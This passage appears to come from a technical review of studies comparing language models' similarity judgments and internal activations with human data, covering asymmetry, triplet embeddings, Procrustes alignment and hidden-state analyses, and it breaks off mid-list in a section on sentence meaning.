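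Newer models may be less sensitive to position, at least within documents. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to rate the similarity of two documents that differed in one sentence. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave ratings up to 5.3 and 6.0 points lower, out of 100, when the changed sentence was in the first half instead of the second. For the other models, including three versions of GPT-5.6, the difference was at most about one point when the sentence appeared in its original context. Gemma's largest bias fell from 6.0 to 0.9 points when the team removed descriptions of the score ranges from the prompt. A position effect found with one model and prompt therefore may not carry over to another. The study didn't report the effect of swapping the two documents, a test that would be closer to Tversky's experiment.

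To separate the subject of a comparison from its position, one could ask four questions about each pair:

| | North Korea first | China first |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea is the subject | How similar is North Korea to China? | Take China. How similar is North Korea to it? |
| China is the subject | Take North Korea. How similar is China to it? | How similar is China to North Korea? |

Swapping the names in an ordinary question compares only the top left question with the bottom right one, so subject and position change together. With all four questions, a difference between the row averages would be an effect of the subject, and a difference between the column averages would be an effect of position. Each row and each column contains one question of each wording, so a general effect of the wording cancels out.

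Even if a model's similarity rating depends on which country is the subject, that wouldn't show that prominence is the cause, because North Korea and China also differ in the length of their names and how often they appear in text. Using invented countries could help control for these differences. A prompt could give eight facts about one country and fourteen about the other, with six in common, and then swap the names and the order of the descriptions. If prominence matters in the way Tversky proposed, the direction of the asymmetry should depend on which country has the longer description. Invented countries would also help because North Korea and China are a textbook example of asymmetry, which may be in the model's training data.

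The researcher should also ask each question several times without changing anything. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures how often a model changes its judgment of which of two answers is better when their order is swapped. That measure combines position bias with randomness in the model's judgments. Repeating the question in the same order shows how much inconsistency comes from randomness alone.

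### Asymmetry from points in a space

Even if these controls revealed a real effect of prominence, that wouldn't show that the model stores countries as lists of features, because the asymmetry could come from how it compares them. In *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces*, Kaushik and Thompson had ChatGPT 3.5 write 50 phrases about each country and turned each phrase into a vector with BERT. They therefore represented each country as a set of 50 points in an ordinary metric space instead of a single point.

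They compared countries using a directed version of the Hausdorff distance:

d(X→Y) = max over x in X of [min over y in Y of d(x,y)]

The function finds the distance from each phrase about the first country to the closest phrase about the second, then takes the largest of these distances. For example, suppose the phrases about North Korea are at points 1 and 2 on a line, and those about China are at 1, 2 and 6. Both of North Korea's points are also in China's set, so the distance from North Korea to China is 0. But North Korea's closest point to China's 6 is 2, so the distance from China to North Korea is 4. The distances between individual points are symmetric, so the asymmetry comes entirely from how the function combines them.

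This resembles the contrast model when only the first item's distinctive features count, except that the most distinctive feature alone determines the result. It doesn't show that one point per country would produce asymmetry, and 50 phrases about a country are rather like a list of features.

The function's asymmetries correlated with those in 198 people's ratings of 334 ordered pairs of countries, and did so more closely than asymmetries from Nematzadeh's probabilities. The match was best when the phrases listed everything great about a country, but balanced descriptions predicted overall similarity better. Each ordered pair had only about eleven ratings, so the human asymmetries were probably noisy as well.

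The directed distance can't violate the triangle inequality by itself. Every phrase in X has a match in Y no further away than d(X→Y), and that match has one in Z no further away than d(Y→Z). So every phrase in X lies within the sum of those distances from some phrase in Z. Any violations in the model's results must come from a later step or a different measure of distance between phrases. For example, Kaushik and Thompson converted distances to probabilities, which can create violations. If the average distance is 11 and the standard deviation is 1, distances of 10, 10 and 12 become probabilities of 0.16, 0.16 and 0.84, which give similarities of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.16. The product of the first two similarities is 0.71, far more than the third, although the original distances easily satisfied the inequality. The paper also reverses the sign of the condition for a violation, so its histogram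 doesn't reliably show how many there were.

### The tests that are still missing

Nobody seems to have tested prompted models' similarity judgments for Tversky's diagnosticity effect or violations of the triangle inequality, or measured their centrality and reciprocity. Nobody seems to have repeated the country experiment with models from 2025 or 2026 either. A study by Aksoy and colleagues provides some evidence on minimality. Gemma 4 gave identical documents a score of 100 more than 99% of the time when it rated them directly. When it instead broke each document into simple statements for a program to compare, identical documents averaged only 58, because it broke up the same text differently each time. Low similarity between an item and itself can therefore come from noise in the procedure.

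The work closest to diagnosticity studies choices in general rather than similarity judgments. Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested GPT models for four ways an extra option can change a choice. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) added options to classification problems for a model called Jev. Adding a near copy of an option changed its top choice in 15% of cases in a set of banking questions, and other additions changed it in 5–6%. The shift was larger when a similar option came first in the list. These results make a context effect on similarity judgments plausible, but such an effect could come from vote-splitting or list position rather than diagnosticity.

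To test for diagnosticity without vote-splitting, a researcher could show the model a third country but not let the model choose it. The researcher might name Austria, Sweden, Hungary and either Poland or Norway, then ask whether Sweden or Hungary is more similar to Austria. If diagnosticity affects the model, the model should choose Sweden more often when the third country is Poland. The researcher would have to vary the order of the names, include an unrelated third country for comparison, and use many new sets in case the model has memorised this set.

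Researchers could test the triangle inequality by giving models written descriptions of plants like Tversky and Gati's, which differ in their pots and in the length of their leaves. They could find the constant that makes the distances between leaf lengths additive, add it to every distance, and check whether plants that differ in both respects are still farther apart than the triangle inequality allows.

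Researchers can calculate centrality and reciprocity from a complete table of ratings, without special prompts. They could calculate both for a set of fruits with and without the word "fruit", and compare the results with those from people rating the same words. The main difficulty would be ties. If a model rates an apple as 0.8 similar to both "fruit" and a pear, and nothing else higher, the apple has no single nearest neighbour, and many such ties could change both measures. Using token probabilities to calculate expected ratings would separate most of them. If those probabilities aren't available, researchers could break the ties at random many times and report how much the results vary.

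## Choosing the most similar item instead of rating pairs

Researchers can ask for choices instead of ratings, which avoids the ties that rating scales produce and keeps answers from depending on how a respondent uses the scale. In a triplet judgment, the respondent either says which of two items is more similar to a third, called the anchor, or picks the odd one out of three.

Suppose Ann would rate the similarity of a fox and a wolf as 0.5 and that of a fox and a hen as 0.2. Ben gives higher ratings in general and would say 0.9 and 0.6. If Ann rates only the first pair and Ben only the second, the similarity matrix will contain 0.5 and 0.6, which puts the pairs in the wrong order. The same problem can arise with ratings from two models, or from one model under two prompts. But if asked whether a wolf or a hen is more like a fox, both Ann and Ben would choose the wolf. This is why *Cat,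 Rat, Meow* (2025) compares models' internal activations with human choices instead of ratings.

Choices have disadvantages too. A single choice shows which item is closer to the anchor but not by how much, and respondents have to choose even when neither option resembles it. The number of possible questions also grows too quickly to ask them all, since 30 items make 4,060 sets of three and 1,854 items make more than a billion. Researchers therefore ask a sample of the questions and fit a map to predict the answers to the rest.

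### Fitting a map to choices

Ordinal embedding places items as points so that the distances between them reproduce the choices. It assumes that respondents usually choose the closer item but sometimes don't. If the anchor is i and the options are j and k, one common formula for the probability of choosing j is

P(j) = 1 / (1 + e^(Dᵢⱼ − Dᵢₖ))

where Dᵢⱼ is the squared distance between i and j. If both options are equally far from the anchor, the probability is 0.5. The loss for one triplet is −ln P, where P is the probability the map gives to the choice the respondent actually made.

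Suppose a map puts a shovel at 0 on a line, a spanner at 1 and an alligator at 2. The squared distances from the shovel are 1 and 4, so the probability that the respondent chooses the spanner is 1/(1 + e^(−3)), or 0.95. The loss is 0.05 for choosing the spanner and 3.05 for choosing the alligator. A program adds up the losses for all the triplets and moves the points until the total stops falling. Choosing the alligator therefore moves it towards the shovel, though other choices involving the same items may move it back.

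If a map fits every choice, enlarging it lowers the loss further, because the probability it assigns to each choice moves closer to 1. The map's size therefore depends on how consistent the choices are, and researchers ignore size when they compare maps. They also set aside some of the choices before fitting and check how many of them the map predicts.

The number of choices needed to place n items in d dimensions grows roughly with d × n × log₂n. The logarithm makes sense because finding a number's place in a sorted list of 128 takes about seven comparisons, and each item needs a place on every dimension. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, used 128 objects and 30 dimensions, for which the formula gives 26,880 choices. They collected 35,000 choices from each model, out of about a million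 possible questions.

### Dimensions that people can name

The largest collection of human triplet judgments uses THINGS, a set of 1,854 everyday objects from aardvark to zucchini, with photographs of each. Martin Hebart and his co-workers showed 12,340 people three photographs at a time and asked for the odd one out, which gave them 4.7 million choices. They analysed these with SPoSE (sparse positive similarity embedding), which gives each object a list of numbers, none of them negative. The similarity of two objects is the inner product of their lists. The probability that k is the odd one out is

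P(k) = e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) / (e^(xᵢ·xⱼ) + e^(xᵢ·xₖ) + e^(xⱼ·xₖ))

so k is likely to be the odd one out when i and j are very similar. Here are invented numbers for three objects:

| | Food | Round | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| banana | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The inner product is 2.25 for apple and banana, 0.5 for apple and car, and 0 for banana and car. The probability that the car is the odd one out is therefore 9.49/(9.49 + 1.65 + 1), or 0.78, and the loss if someone picks it is −ln 0.78, or 0.25. SPoSE adds a penalty to the total loss equal to a constant λ times the sum of all the numbers in all the lists. The penalty pushes a number to zero unless that number helps to predict enough choices.

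These two restrictions make the dimensions easier to name. The axes of an ordinary map are arbitrary. Rotating the lists in SPoSE wouldn't change the inner products, but it would usually create negative numbers, which the method forbids, or turn zeros into positive numbers, which the penalty discourages. As a result, a few objects tend to score highly on each axis and most score zero, so people can name an axis by looking at the objects with the highest scores. Only dimensions on which both objects score above zero add to their similarity, much as in Tversky's contrast model when only shared features count.

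Researchers can also work out which dimension mattered most to a choice by removing each dimension in turn and recalculating the probability of that choice. When E, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, removing the food dimension lowered the probability that the car is the odd one out from 0.78 to 0.27, while removing roundness raised it slightly, to 0.83.

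An earlier analysis of 1.46 million choices found 49 dimensions, and the analysis of all 4.7 million found 66, so the number isn't a fixed fact about the human mind.

### GPT-3.5 as a participant

In *Characterizing Human and Zero-Shot GPT-3.5 Object-Similarity Judgments*, McKnight and Fyshe (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the same 1.46 million sets of three objects, as words instead of photographs. Unlike people, the model strongly favoured some positions in the list. McKnight and Fyshe say they therefore used all six orders of each set and took the most common answer. However, they report 4.4 million responses, which is only about three per set. The experiment cost $722.

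SPoSE produced 39 sizeable dimensions from GPT-3.5's choices. Six members of the research team looked at photographs of objects along each dimension and suggested names, such as "food-related", "animal-related, organic" and "(melee) weapon, long/thin". More than half of the dimensions correlated above .5 with a human dimension that had a similar name. GPT-3.5's largest dimension, "round, outdoors", was quite different from the largest human dimension.

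The overall match was weaker than you would expect from the names. Similarities from GPT-3.5's map correlated at .437 with those from human choices, while a map made from an eighth of the human data reached .853. Adding GPT-3.5's answers to the human data lowered the match at every proportion McKnight and Fyshe tried, even though it made the data set larger.

Random mistakes should largely have averaged out over more than a million choices, so some of the difference is probably systematic. Some of it probably comes from the photographs. GPT-3.5's map was particularly poor at reproducing dimensions such as "red", "colorful" and "wood/brownish", which people can see in a picture but which an object's name may not bring to mind.

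### Laying one map over another

Procrustes alignment, which Sanders and colleagues used on maps of rocks, can also measure how well two whole maps match. Once a program has shifted, rotated, flipped and rescaled the model's map to fit the human one, the measure of fit is

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain between matching points) / (squared distances of the human points from their centre)

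with both sums taken over all items.

For example, suppose the human map puts four items at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), while the model's map stretches the horizontal axis and puts them at (2, 0), (0, 1), (−2, 0) and (0, −1). Rotating the model's map doesn't improve the fit, and the best rescaling multiplies it by 0.6. This leaves gaps of 0.2 for the two items on the horizontal axis and 0.4 for the other two, so the sum of the squared gaps is 0.40. The squared distances of the human points from the centre sum to 4, so R² is 1 − 0.40/4 = 0.90.

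Rotation can partly align even unrelated maps, so the baseline R² should be above zero. With 128 points scattered evenly at random in 30 dimensions, it would be roughly 0.15. It would be lower if the points spread mainly in a few directions, as those in real maps often do.

### One structure or several?

If a person's feature lists, choices and ratings all lead to the same map, the simplest explanation is that one underlying structure guides all three. Each task has its own errors. Raters favour round numbers, people listing features leave out those that are hard to describe, and a choice may depend on which third item is present. Errors this different are unlikely to produce the same map by accident. A model's close match with people on a single task is weaker evidence, because the model could have learned that task without using the same structure for anything else.

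In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and co-workers (2023) compared tasks in this way, using fifteen tools and fifteen reptiles and amphibians. The feature lists came from an earlier study of Dutch speakers in Belgium. Eighteen Americans made 3,600 triplet choices, and ten rated every pair from 1 to 7. The team made a three-dimensional map from each task and compared the maps using a squared Procrustes correlation, which is equivalent to the R² above. The maps from features and choices shared 96% of their variation, those from features and ratings 84%, and those from choices and ratings 72%. The agreement is impressive given the differences in language, country and task.

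GPT-3 then did the same tasks. It listed features of each item five times, which produced 580 different features, and answered yes or no to questions such as whether alligators are ectothermic for every combination of item and feature. It said yes to 45% of the 17,400 combinations. For the triplets, it got the same questions as people. This is how much of the variation in each human map GPT-3's maps accounted for:

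| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human choices | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| Choices | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| Ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's maps agreed with each other less than people's did. The maps from its features and its choices shared 72% of their variation, and the map from its ratings shared less than half with either. Suresh and colleagues suggest that the model may have no stable conceptual core, because it calculates its representation of each word from the surrounding text, including the instructions.

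Their figures support a narrower conclusion, that most of the disagreement comes from GPT-3's ratings. In their table, the map from GPT-3's choices accounted for 69–82% of the variation, although they also conclude that it didn't align with people's. GPT-3's features and choices agreed with each other as well as people's choices and ratings did, though not nearly as well as people's features and choices did.

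GPT-3's ratings may also have been a poor measure of whatever structure it had. The human ratings were averages over ten people, whereas GPT-3 seems to have given one whole number per pair. If two tasks measure the same structure with independent errors, the share of variation they have in common is the product of their reliabilities. With hypothetical reliabilities of .98 for features and .50 for ratings, the two would share only 49% of their variation. Repeating the rating task with several wordings would have shown how much of the disagreement between the tasks came from errors in the ratings.

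High agreement can also be misleading when items form two broad groups, as tools and reptiles do, or warm and cold colours. Suppose the average distance between a tool and a reptile exceeds the average distance within a group by four times the standard deviation of distances within each kind of pair. Two tables of distances that agreed only on this split would still correlate at .80, and so share 64% of their variation. GPT-3's choices separated tools from reptiles, but arranged the items within each group very differently from people's choices. Comparing the maps for tools alone and for reptiles alone would have been a harder test.

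Some models didn't reliably distinguish even animals from tools. FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, chose the alligator when asked whether a shovel is more similar to an alligator or a spanner.

### Unrelated words

Using words with no obvious groups removes this shortcut. *Evaluating human-like similarity biases at every scale in Large Language Models* (De Deyne, 2024) used 100 triads of nouns chosen mostly at random, such as "hyena", "radish" and "somersault". Forty people had picked the most related pair in each. The split-half reliability of their choices was above .90, even though Goodman's objection that anything resembles anything in some respect might suggest that people would disagree about such words.

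In this study, GPT-4 explained how each pair in a triad was related and then rated all three pairs from 0 to 20, instead of choosing one. For "clown", "rabbit" and "finger", it connected the clown and the rabbit through a magic show. De Deyne had it rate every triad in all six orders, then divided each pair's total by the sum for the triad, so ratings of 8, 2 and 0 would become 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The correlation between these scores and the shares of people who chose each pair was .84. It was .81 for triads of similar concrete things, such as fruits or vehicles, and .77 for abstract ones, such as emotions or sciences.

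Older word2vec vectors had reached only .52 on the unrelated words. GPT-3.5 did consistently worse than GPT-4 and often failed to rate weakly related pairs because it found no relation between them.

De Deyne also had GPT-4 rate each pair without the third word. The correlation with people's choices barely changed, at .85 for unrelated words. This doesn't quite show that GPT-4 gave consistent answers across tasks. Correlations obey the same version of the triangle inequality as cosines, so two sets of ratings that correlate with people's choices at .84 and .85 could correlate with each other at only .43. De Deyne doesn't report the correlation between GPT-4's two sets of ratings, which would settle the matter. GPT-4 also gave ratings in both tasks, so the tasks differed less from each other than the three given to GPT-3.

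### Which models agree best with people?

Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. They chose 128 THINGS objects that varied in familiarity, size and whether they were alive or artificial. They gave each model the names of three objects, and the model chose which of two was more similar to the third, the anchor. The team fitted a 30-dimensional map to each model's choices and aligned it with the human map from SPoSE.

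Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the best predictor of agreement. In a regression that included all the properties the team measured, it was associated with an R² about 0.13 higher. Longer hidden states, wider feed-forward layers and the ability to process longer texts also predicted closer agreement. The number of parameters correlated with agreement at .45 on its own, but neither it nor the size of the attention components was a significant predictor once the regression included the other properties. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists the size of the attention components among the strongest predictors. Training on images was associated with slightly lower agreement, but the study included few models trained this way.

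These are correlations between models that differ in many ways at once. A few developers have published versions of the same model from several stages of training, which allow a closer comparison:

| R² with the human map | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | After training on checkable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella 3B | .241 | .293 | .374 | – |
| OLMo 7B | .179 | .347 | .357 | .241 |
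| OLMo 13B | .299 | .392 | .406 | .414 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .358 | .301 | .352 | .424 |

Training on example answers helped three of the models but not Llama. Training on problems whose answers a program can check raised Llama's score and sharply lowered OLMo 7B's.

Instruction tuning may improve a model's answers more than its representation of the objects. A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may misread the question or favour the first option. Its choices would then be noisy and produce a poor map, even if its hidden states organised the objects much as people do.

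A 2026 revision of the study added OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which agreed with people less closely than some open models that scored much lower on a standard reasoning benchmark. FastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, also did surprisingly well. The comparison somewhat favours FastText, because the team could use its vectors directly instead of reconstructing a map from choices.

The main results extended beyond objects. Instruction tuning also strongly predicted how well models agreed with people about 213 emotion words. Among the objects, models agreed with people more closely about furniture and containers than about animals and food. They agreed less closely about objects whose names have several meanings.

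### Answering at once or reasoning first

Changde Du and his co-workers state in the title of their 2025 *Nature Machine Intelligence* paper that human-like object concept representations "emerge naturally" in newer, multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. Du is also a lead author of the 2026 study by E and colleagues, which found that how closely such models agree with people depends heavily on whether the models reason before answering.

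The 2026 study tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, an open model that accepts images, on 453,642 human choices from THINGS. Random guessing would match 33.3% of these choices. Because people disagree, even a perfect model of the average person could match only about 68.7%.

| | Immediate answer | Reasoning first | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
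| Qwen3-VL 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The largest model scored only 11% of the way from chance to the human limit when it answered immediately, but 62% when it reasoned first. Testing only immediate answers would have led a researcher to conclude that larger models are less like people.

For the fine-tuning, the team found the SPoSE dimension that mattered most to each human choice and had another language model write an explanation based on it. They then trained Qwen3-VL on both the choices and the explanations. Merely naming the dimension in the prompt lowered the 4B model's agreement from 53.4% to 49.0%.

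The team also compared the 4B model's hidden states with fMRI recordings from four people looking at natural scenes. Fine-tuning made the hidden states match the recordings more closely for all four people. However, the published brain maps show every decrease as a value near zero, so readers can't see where the match got worse. The team says the decreases were negligible.

### Why the studies disagree

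The results are hard to compare because each study measured agreement with people differently:

| Study | Model | Items | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | GPT-3 (choices) | 30 tools and reptiles | squared Procrustes correlation | .80 |
| McKnight and Fyshe | GPT-3.5 | 1,854 objects | correlation of similarities | .437 |
| De Deyne | GPT-4 | 100 unrelated triads | correlation with choice shares | .84 |
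| Studdiford and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B (fully trained) | 128 objects | Procrustes R² | .424 |
| E and colleagues | Qwen3-VL 30B (reasoning) | 1,854 objects | matching choices | 55.4% |

Even the percentage in the last row is better than it looks. With reasoning, the related model Qwen2.5-VL 7B matched only 56.6% of human choices, but for a subset of 48 objects, the similarities calculated from its choices correlated with people's at .73. Averaging over many triplets removes much of the noise in single choices.

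Newer models don't always score higher. GPT-3.5 came after GPT-3, but it shared only 19% of the variation with people (a correlation of .437), compared with 80% for GPT-3's choices. Much of this difference is probably due to the items. The GPT-3 experiment used thirty tools and reptiles, which are easy to divide into two groups, whereas THINGS requires many finer distinctions. People also saw photographs in THINGS but read words in the GPT-3 experiment. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on unrelated words is more likely to reflect model generation, because both models did the same task.

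Instruction tuning can't be the whole explanation either, because FLAN-T5 XXL was instruction-tuned and still matched a shovel with an alligator. Reasoning probably accounts for some of GPT-4's success, since De Deyne asked it to explain each relation before rating it. Suresh and colleagues also found that reasoning brought models' maps closer to people's, but it made the maps from different tasks more consistent for only some models.

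The favourable studies and the GPT-3 study also conflict less than their titles suggest, because they tested different things. GPT-3's features and choices matched people's fairly well, and the main finding against it was that its results were inconsistent across tasks. The larger studies of open models used only triplet choices, so even a close match with people's choices can't show whether the same structure would appear in the models' ratings or feature lists.

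To find out, researchers could give a recent model all three tasks, with several wordings of each and with items from a single category as well as from many. They could also give people the same tasks with the same wordings, then estimate each task's reliability and correct for it. If the model's ratings and choices still led to different maps, noise would no longer be a good explanation, and the case against a single underlying structure would be much stronger than it was for GPT-3.

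## Do the judgments match the model's internal activations?

Comparing an open model's similarity judgments with its own hidden states is the most direct test of whether judgments reveal representational structure, because both come from the same system. Researchers can read all of the model's hidden states for every word in every prompt, but the same test is much harder to run on people. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* compared a language model with brain activity using scans of three people who had looked at 8,740 photographs over twelve sessions, and each point in such a scan combines the activity of many neurons.

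### Which activations to compare

Each layer has its own hidden state for "dog", so the researcher has to choose a layer. The choice matters because the similarities between words change from layer to layer.

The researcher also has to choose which token's hidden state to use. The state at the word "dog" contains what the model has computed about dogs from that word and the text before it. The state at the end of the prompt, which the number probes used, can also contain the result of comparing two items. This state is closer to the answer, but it may show more about the comparison than about how the model stores either item. When a word spans several tokens, some studies average their states and others use only the last one.

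A word's hidden state also depends on the text before it. "Bat" has one hidden state after a sentence about caves and another after a sentence about baseball. Researchers can give the model the word alone, put it in a question about its meaning, or average its hidden states over many ordinary sentences.

Finally, most studies centre the hidden states before calculating cosines, by subtracting the average state over all words. Hidden states tend to point in roughly the same direction whatever the word, which makes all the cosines high. Suppose the state for "dog" is (10, 1) and the state for "hammer" is (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, although their second numbers are opposite. If the average is (10, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine is −1.

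### Eight models compared with themselves

Schiekiera and colleagues ran the test on eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common English nouns and more than 17.5 million trials. About 12.5 million were forced choices, in which the model picked from a list of sixteen words the two most similar or closely related to a given noun. In the rest, the model listed five words it associated with a noun, repeating this 126 times per noun.

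The team measured how similar "dog" and "cat" are by comparing their response profiles, the sets of words the model picked for each, rather than by whether it picked "cat" for "dog". Every other noun appears once among the options for "dog", and the model picks about 626 of the 4,999. If 250 of those words are also in the profile for "cat", the cosine between the two profiles is 250/626, or 0.40, compared with about 0.13 for two random profiles.

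For most of the analysis, the team also gave less weight to words that the model picks for almost anything. If every answer is valid, each pick has a weight of

log(5,000 / c)

where c is the number of nouns for which the model picked that word. A word picked for 50 nouns has a weight of 4.6, and one picked for 2,500 has a weight of only 0.7.

Two words can therefore have very similar profiles even if the model never picks one for the other, so the study doesn't directly validate similarity ratings from 0 to 1. It shows how much structure researchers can recover from thousands of choices about each word. A single rating for "dog" and "cat" might match the model's hidden states better or worse than those profiles do.

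The team correlated the profile similarities with the cosines between hidden states. For comparison, it did the same with FastText and BERT vectors, and with the average similarities from the other seven models' hidden states. The table gives the average correlations over all models, layers and contexts, and the share of a word's five nearest neighbours that the two sources have in common.

| Compared with a model's hidden states | Correlation | Shared nearest neighbours |
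|---|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | .74 | 51% |
| The model's forced choices | .43 | 20% |
| FastText | .20 | 15% |
| The model's free associations | .18 | 18% |
| BERT | .11 | 16% |

The forced choices partly match the hidden states, with a correlation of .43, or about 18% shared variation. Noise may explain some of the mismatch, because whether the model picks a word depends on which fifteen other words happen to be on the list. Repeating the experiment with newly shuffled lists would show how reliable the profiles are.

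Free association did much worse overall, but almost as well for the nearest neighbours. It probably did worse because the models produced so few different words. In 630 associations for a noun, a model gave only about 22 different words on average, whereas forced choice made it pick more than 600. Two unrelated nouns often share no associations, so their similarity is zero, and free association can't show which of two distant pairs is closer. This result doesn't mean that association in general is a poor guide to a model's hidden states.

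### How much the context changes

The match depended on the context in which the model read the noun and on the layer. The team took each noun's hidden states from four contexts: 50 ordinary sentences, the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and the instructions for each of the two tasks. With the ordinary sentences, the average correlation with forced choices was .35 and peaked about 72% of the way through the layers. In the other three contexts, it was .43 to .46 and peaked about 30% of the way through.

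The three prompts probably gave better matches because they focus on the word itself, while averaging over ordinary sentences mixes different senses and topics. It is less likely that the task instructions helped because the hidden states then came from the same task as the answers. The instructions for free association worked just as well for predicting forced choices, and FastText and BERT also matched the hidden states better in these three contexts.

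Averaged over layers, the correlation ranged from .08 for Qwen2.5 7B with ordinary sentences to .55 for Gemma 2 9B with the forced-choice instructions. Researchers who tested only one model in one context could have concluded that behaviour reveals a good deal about internal structure or almost nothing, depending on the model and context they chose.

### Does a model's behaviour reveal anything about that model?

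In the table, the hidden states of other models predicted a model's similarities far better than its own choices did. Someone guessing how a closed model organises nouns might therefore do better to average the hidden states of several open models than to ask the closed model millions of questions. This assumes that the closed model resembles the open ones, which were all fairly small.

To find out what the choices add, Schiekiera and colleagues fitted a regression to pairs drawn from 4,000 of the nouns and used it to predict the hidden-state similarities of all 499,500 pairs of the other 1,000. FastText, BERT and the other models together explained an average of 56.9% of the variation. Adding forced choices raised this by 2.2 percentage points, and adding free associations raised it by 0.2. (With both included, the paper gives a total of 58.7%, slightly less than these gains imply.)

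So forced choices contain some information about a particular model's hidden states, but not much beyond what the other models' hidden states already provide. The gain was larger in some cases, such as Gemma 2 9B with ordinary sentences, where adding the model's behaviour explained another 15.9% of the variation. The other models' hidden states were less informative in that context, which left more for behaviour to explain.

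The models' choices differ much more than this small gain might suggest. The team trained a classifier to recognise which of the eight models had produced a noun's profile, then tested it on new nouns. It was right 99.96% of the time with forced choices and up to 58.7% with free associations, compared with 12.5% for guessing. But a profile can identify a model without showing how the model organises nouns. For example, a model that often picks words because of their position in the list would have less consistent profiles, and the classifier could recognise it by its low similarities.

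### Hidden states and answers in small models

*Cat, Rat, Meow* compared both models' hidden states and their answers with human choices. For 2,539 triplets, at least 17 people decided which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. To get a choice from a model's hidden states, the researchers gave the model each word separately and took the option whose hidden state had the higher cosine similarity to the third word's. They also asked the instruction-tuned models the question in words. The table shows how often each method agreed with the majority of people.

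| Model | Hidden states | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 83% |

The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time. The hidden states came close to this in even the smallest models, but the answers of models with about a billion parameters or fewer were no better than guessing. Invalid answers counted as wrong, but only 1% of Llama 3.2 1B's answers were invalid, so they can't explain its score. Its hidden states seem to have contained information that the model didn't use in its answers.

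The researchers reported the score for each model's best layer, which they had chosen using the same triplets, so the hidden-state scores are slightly too high. But with 2,539 triplets, chance moves a score by only about one percentage point, so picking the best layer can't account for gaps of more than 30 points.

A disorderly map from a small model is therefore weak evidence of disorderly representations, but larger models' answers don't necessarily reflect their hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B's answers and its hidden states each agreed with people on 82% of the triplets. They could have agreed with each other on anywhere from 64% of the triplets, if their disagreements with people never overlapped, to 100%, if those disagreements fell on the same triplets. Finding the actual figure would require comparing the model's answers with its hidden states triplet by triplet.

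The paper's examples suggest that the mistakes in the hidden states differ from those in the models' answers. People judged "surfboard" closer to "pier" than to "toothbrush", but in the best layers of all the instruction-tuned models it was closer to "toothbrush". The paper lists ten such triplets for the hidden states and ten on which almost all the models' answers went against people, and no triplet is on both lists. Things of the same type were often closer in the hidden states where people chose associated things. In the example that gave the paper its title, most people said "cat" is closer in meaning to "meow", but in the best layers of all the pretrained models it was closer to "rat".

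Instruction tuning also seemed to change the hidden states. In Qwen2.5 7B, their agreement with human judgments rose from 66% to 79%. However, the researchers gave the pretrained models each word on its own and the instruction-tuned models the same word inside a chat template, so the template may explain some of the difference. *Represented but misread* (2026) used model stitching, which joins the early layers from one stage of a model's training to the later layers from another. This technique could help separate changes in what a model represents from changes in how it uses those representations.

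*Cat, Rat, Meow* raises the possibility that a model's answers can agree with people only about as often as its hidden states do. Its appendix contains an exception among two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which reason in writing before they answer. Their best layers agreed with people only 64% and 71% of the time, but the larger model's answers agreed 80% of the time. A model that can reason at length may not need the similarities to be readable directly from the cosines.

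### Representations of definitions

A word on its own can be ambiguous, so *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* used definitions. The researchers gave Llama 3 70B, a model without instruction tuning, several definitions, each followed by an arrow and the word it defined. The prompt ended with a new definition and an arrow, and the model had to supply the word. They took the hidden state from the second-to-last layer at the final arrow, just before the model answered. With 24 examples, the model gave the right word for 89% of everyday objects.

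The examples also made the similarities more stable. The table of similarities between objects after one example correlated at .80 with the table produced after 120, and this rose to .97 after 24 examples. Different examples led to almost the same structure, which makes this choice of context less arbitrary.

To compare the structure with human judgments, the researchers used SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people rated for similarity rather than association. The cosines between hidden states had a rank correlation of .78 with these ratings, compared with .46 for FastText. The comparison favours Llama because it also received a definition, which gave it information about each concept and showed which sense of the word was meant, while FastText had only the word.

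The hidden states had a smaller advantage on the THINGS triplets. They were 52% accurate, compared with 43% for FastText and 50% for an older set of vectors that combines word2vec with a dictionary.

These results show that, under certain conditions, Llama has an internal structure rather like people's. But the researchers never asked Llama to judge similarity, so they can't show that its judgments would follow that structure. They acknowledge that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate text normally.

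### Who did what to whom

Whole sentences provide a case where hidden states and human judgments point in opposite directions. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, started with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". They compared each one with two others:

- "The author was saved by the lawyer", which has the same meaning but different grammar.
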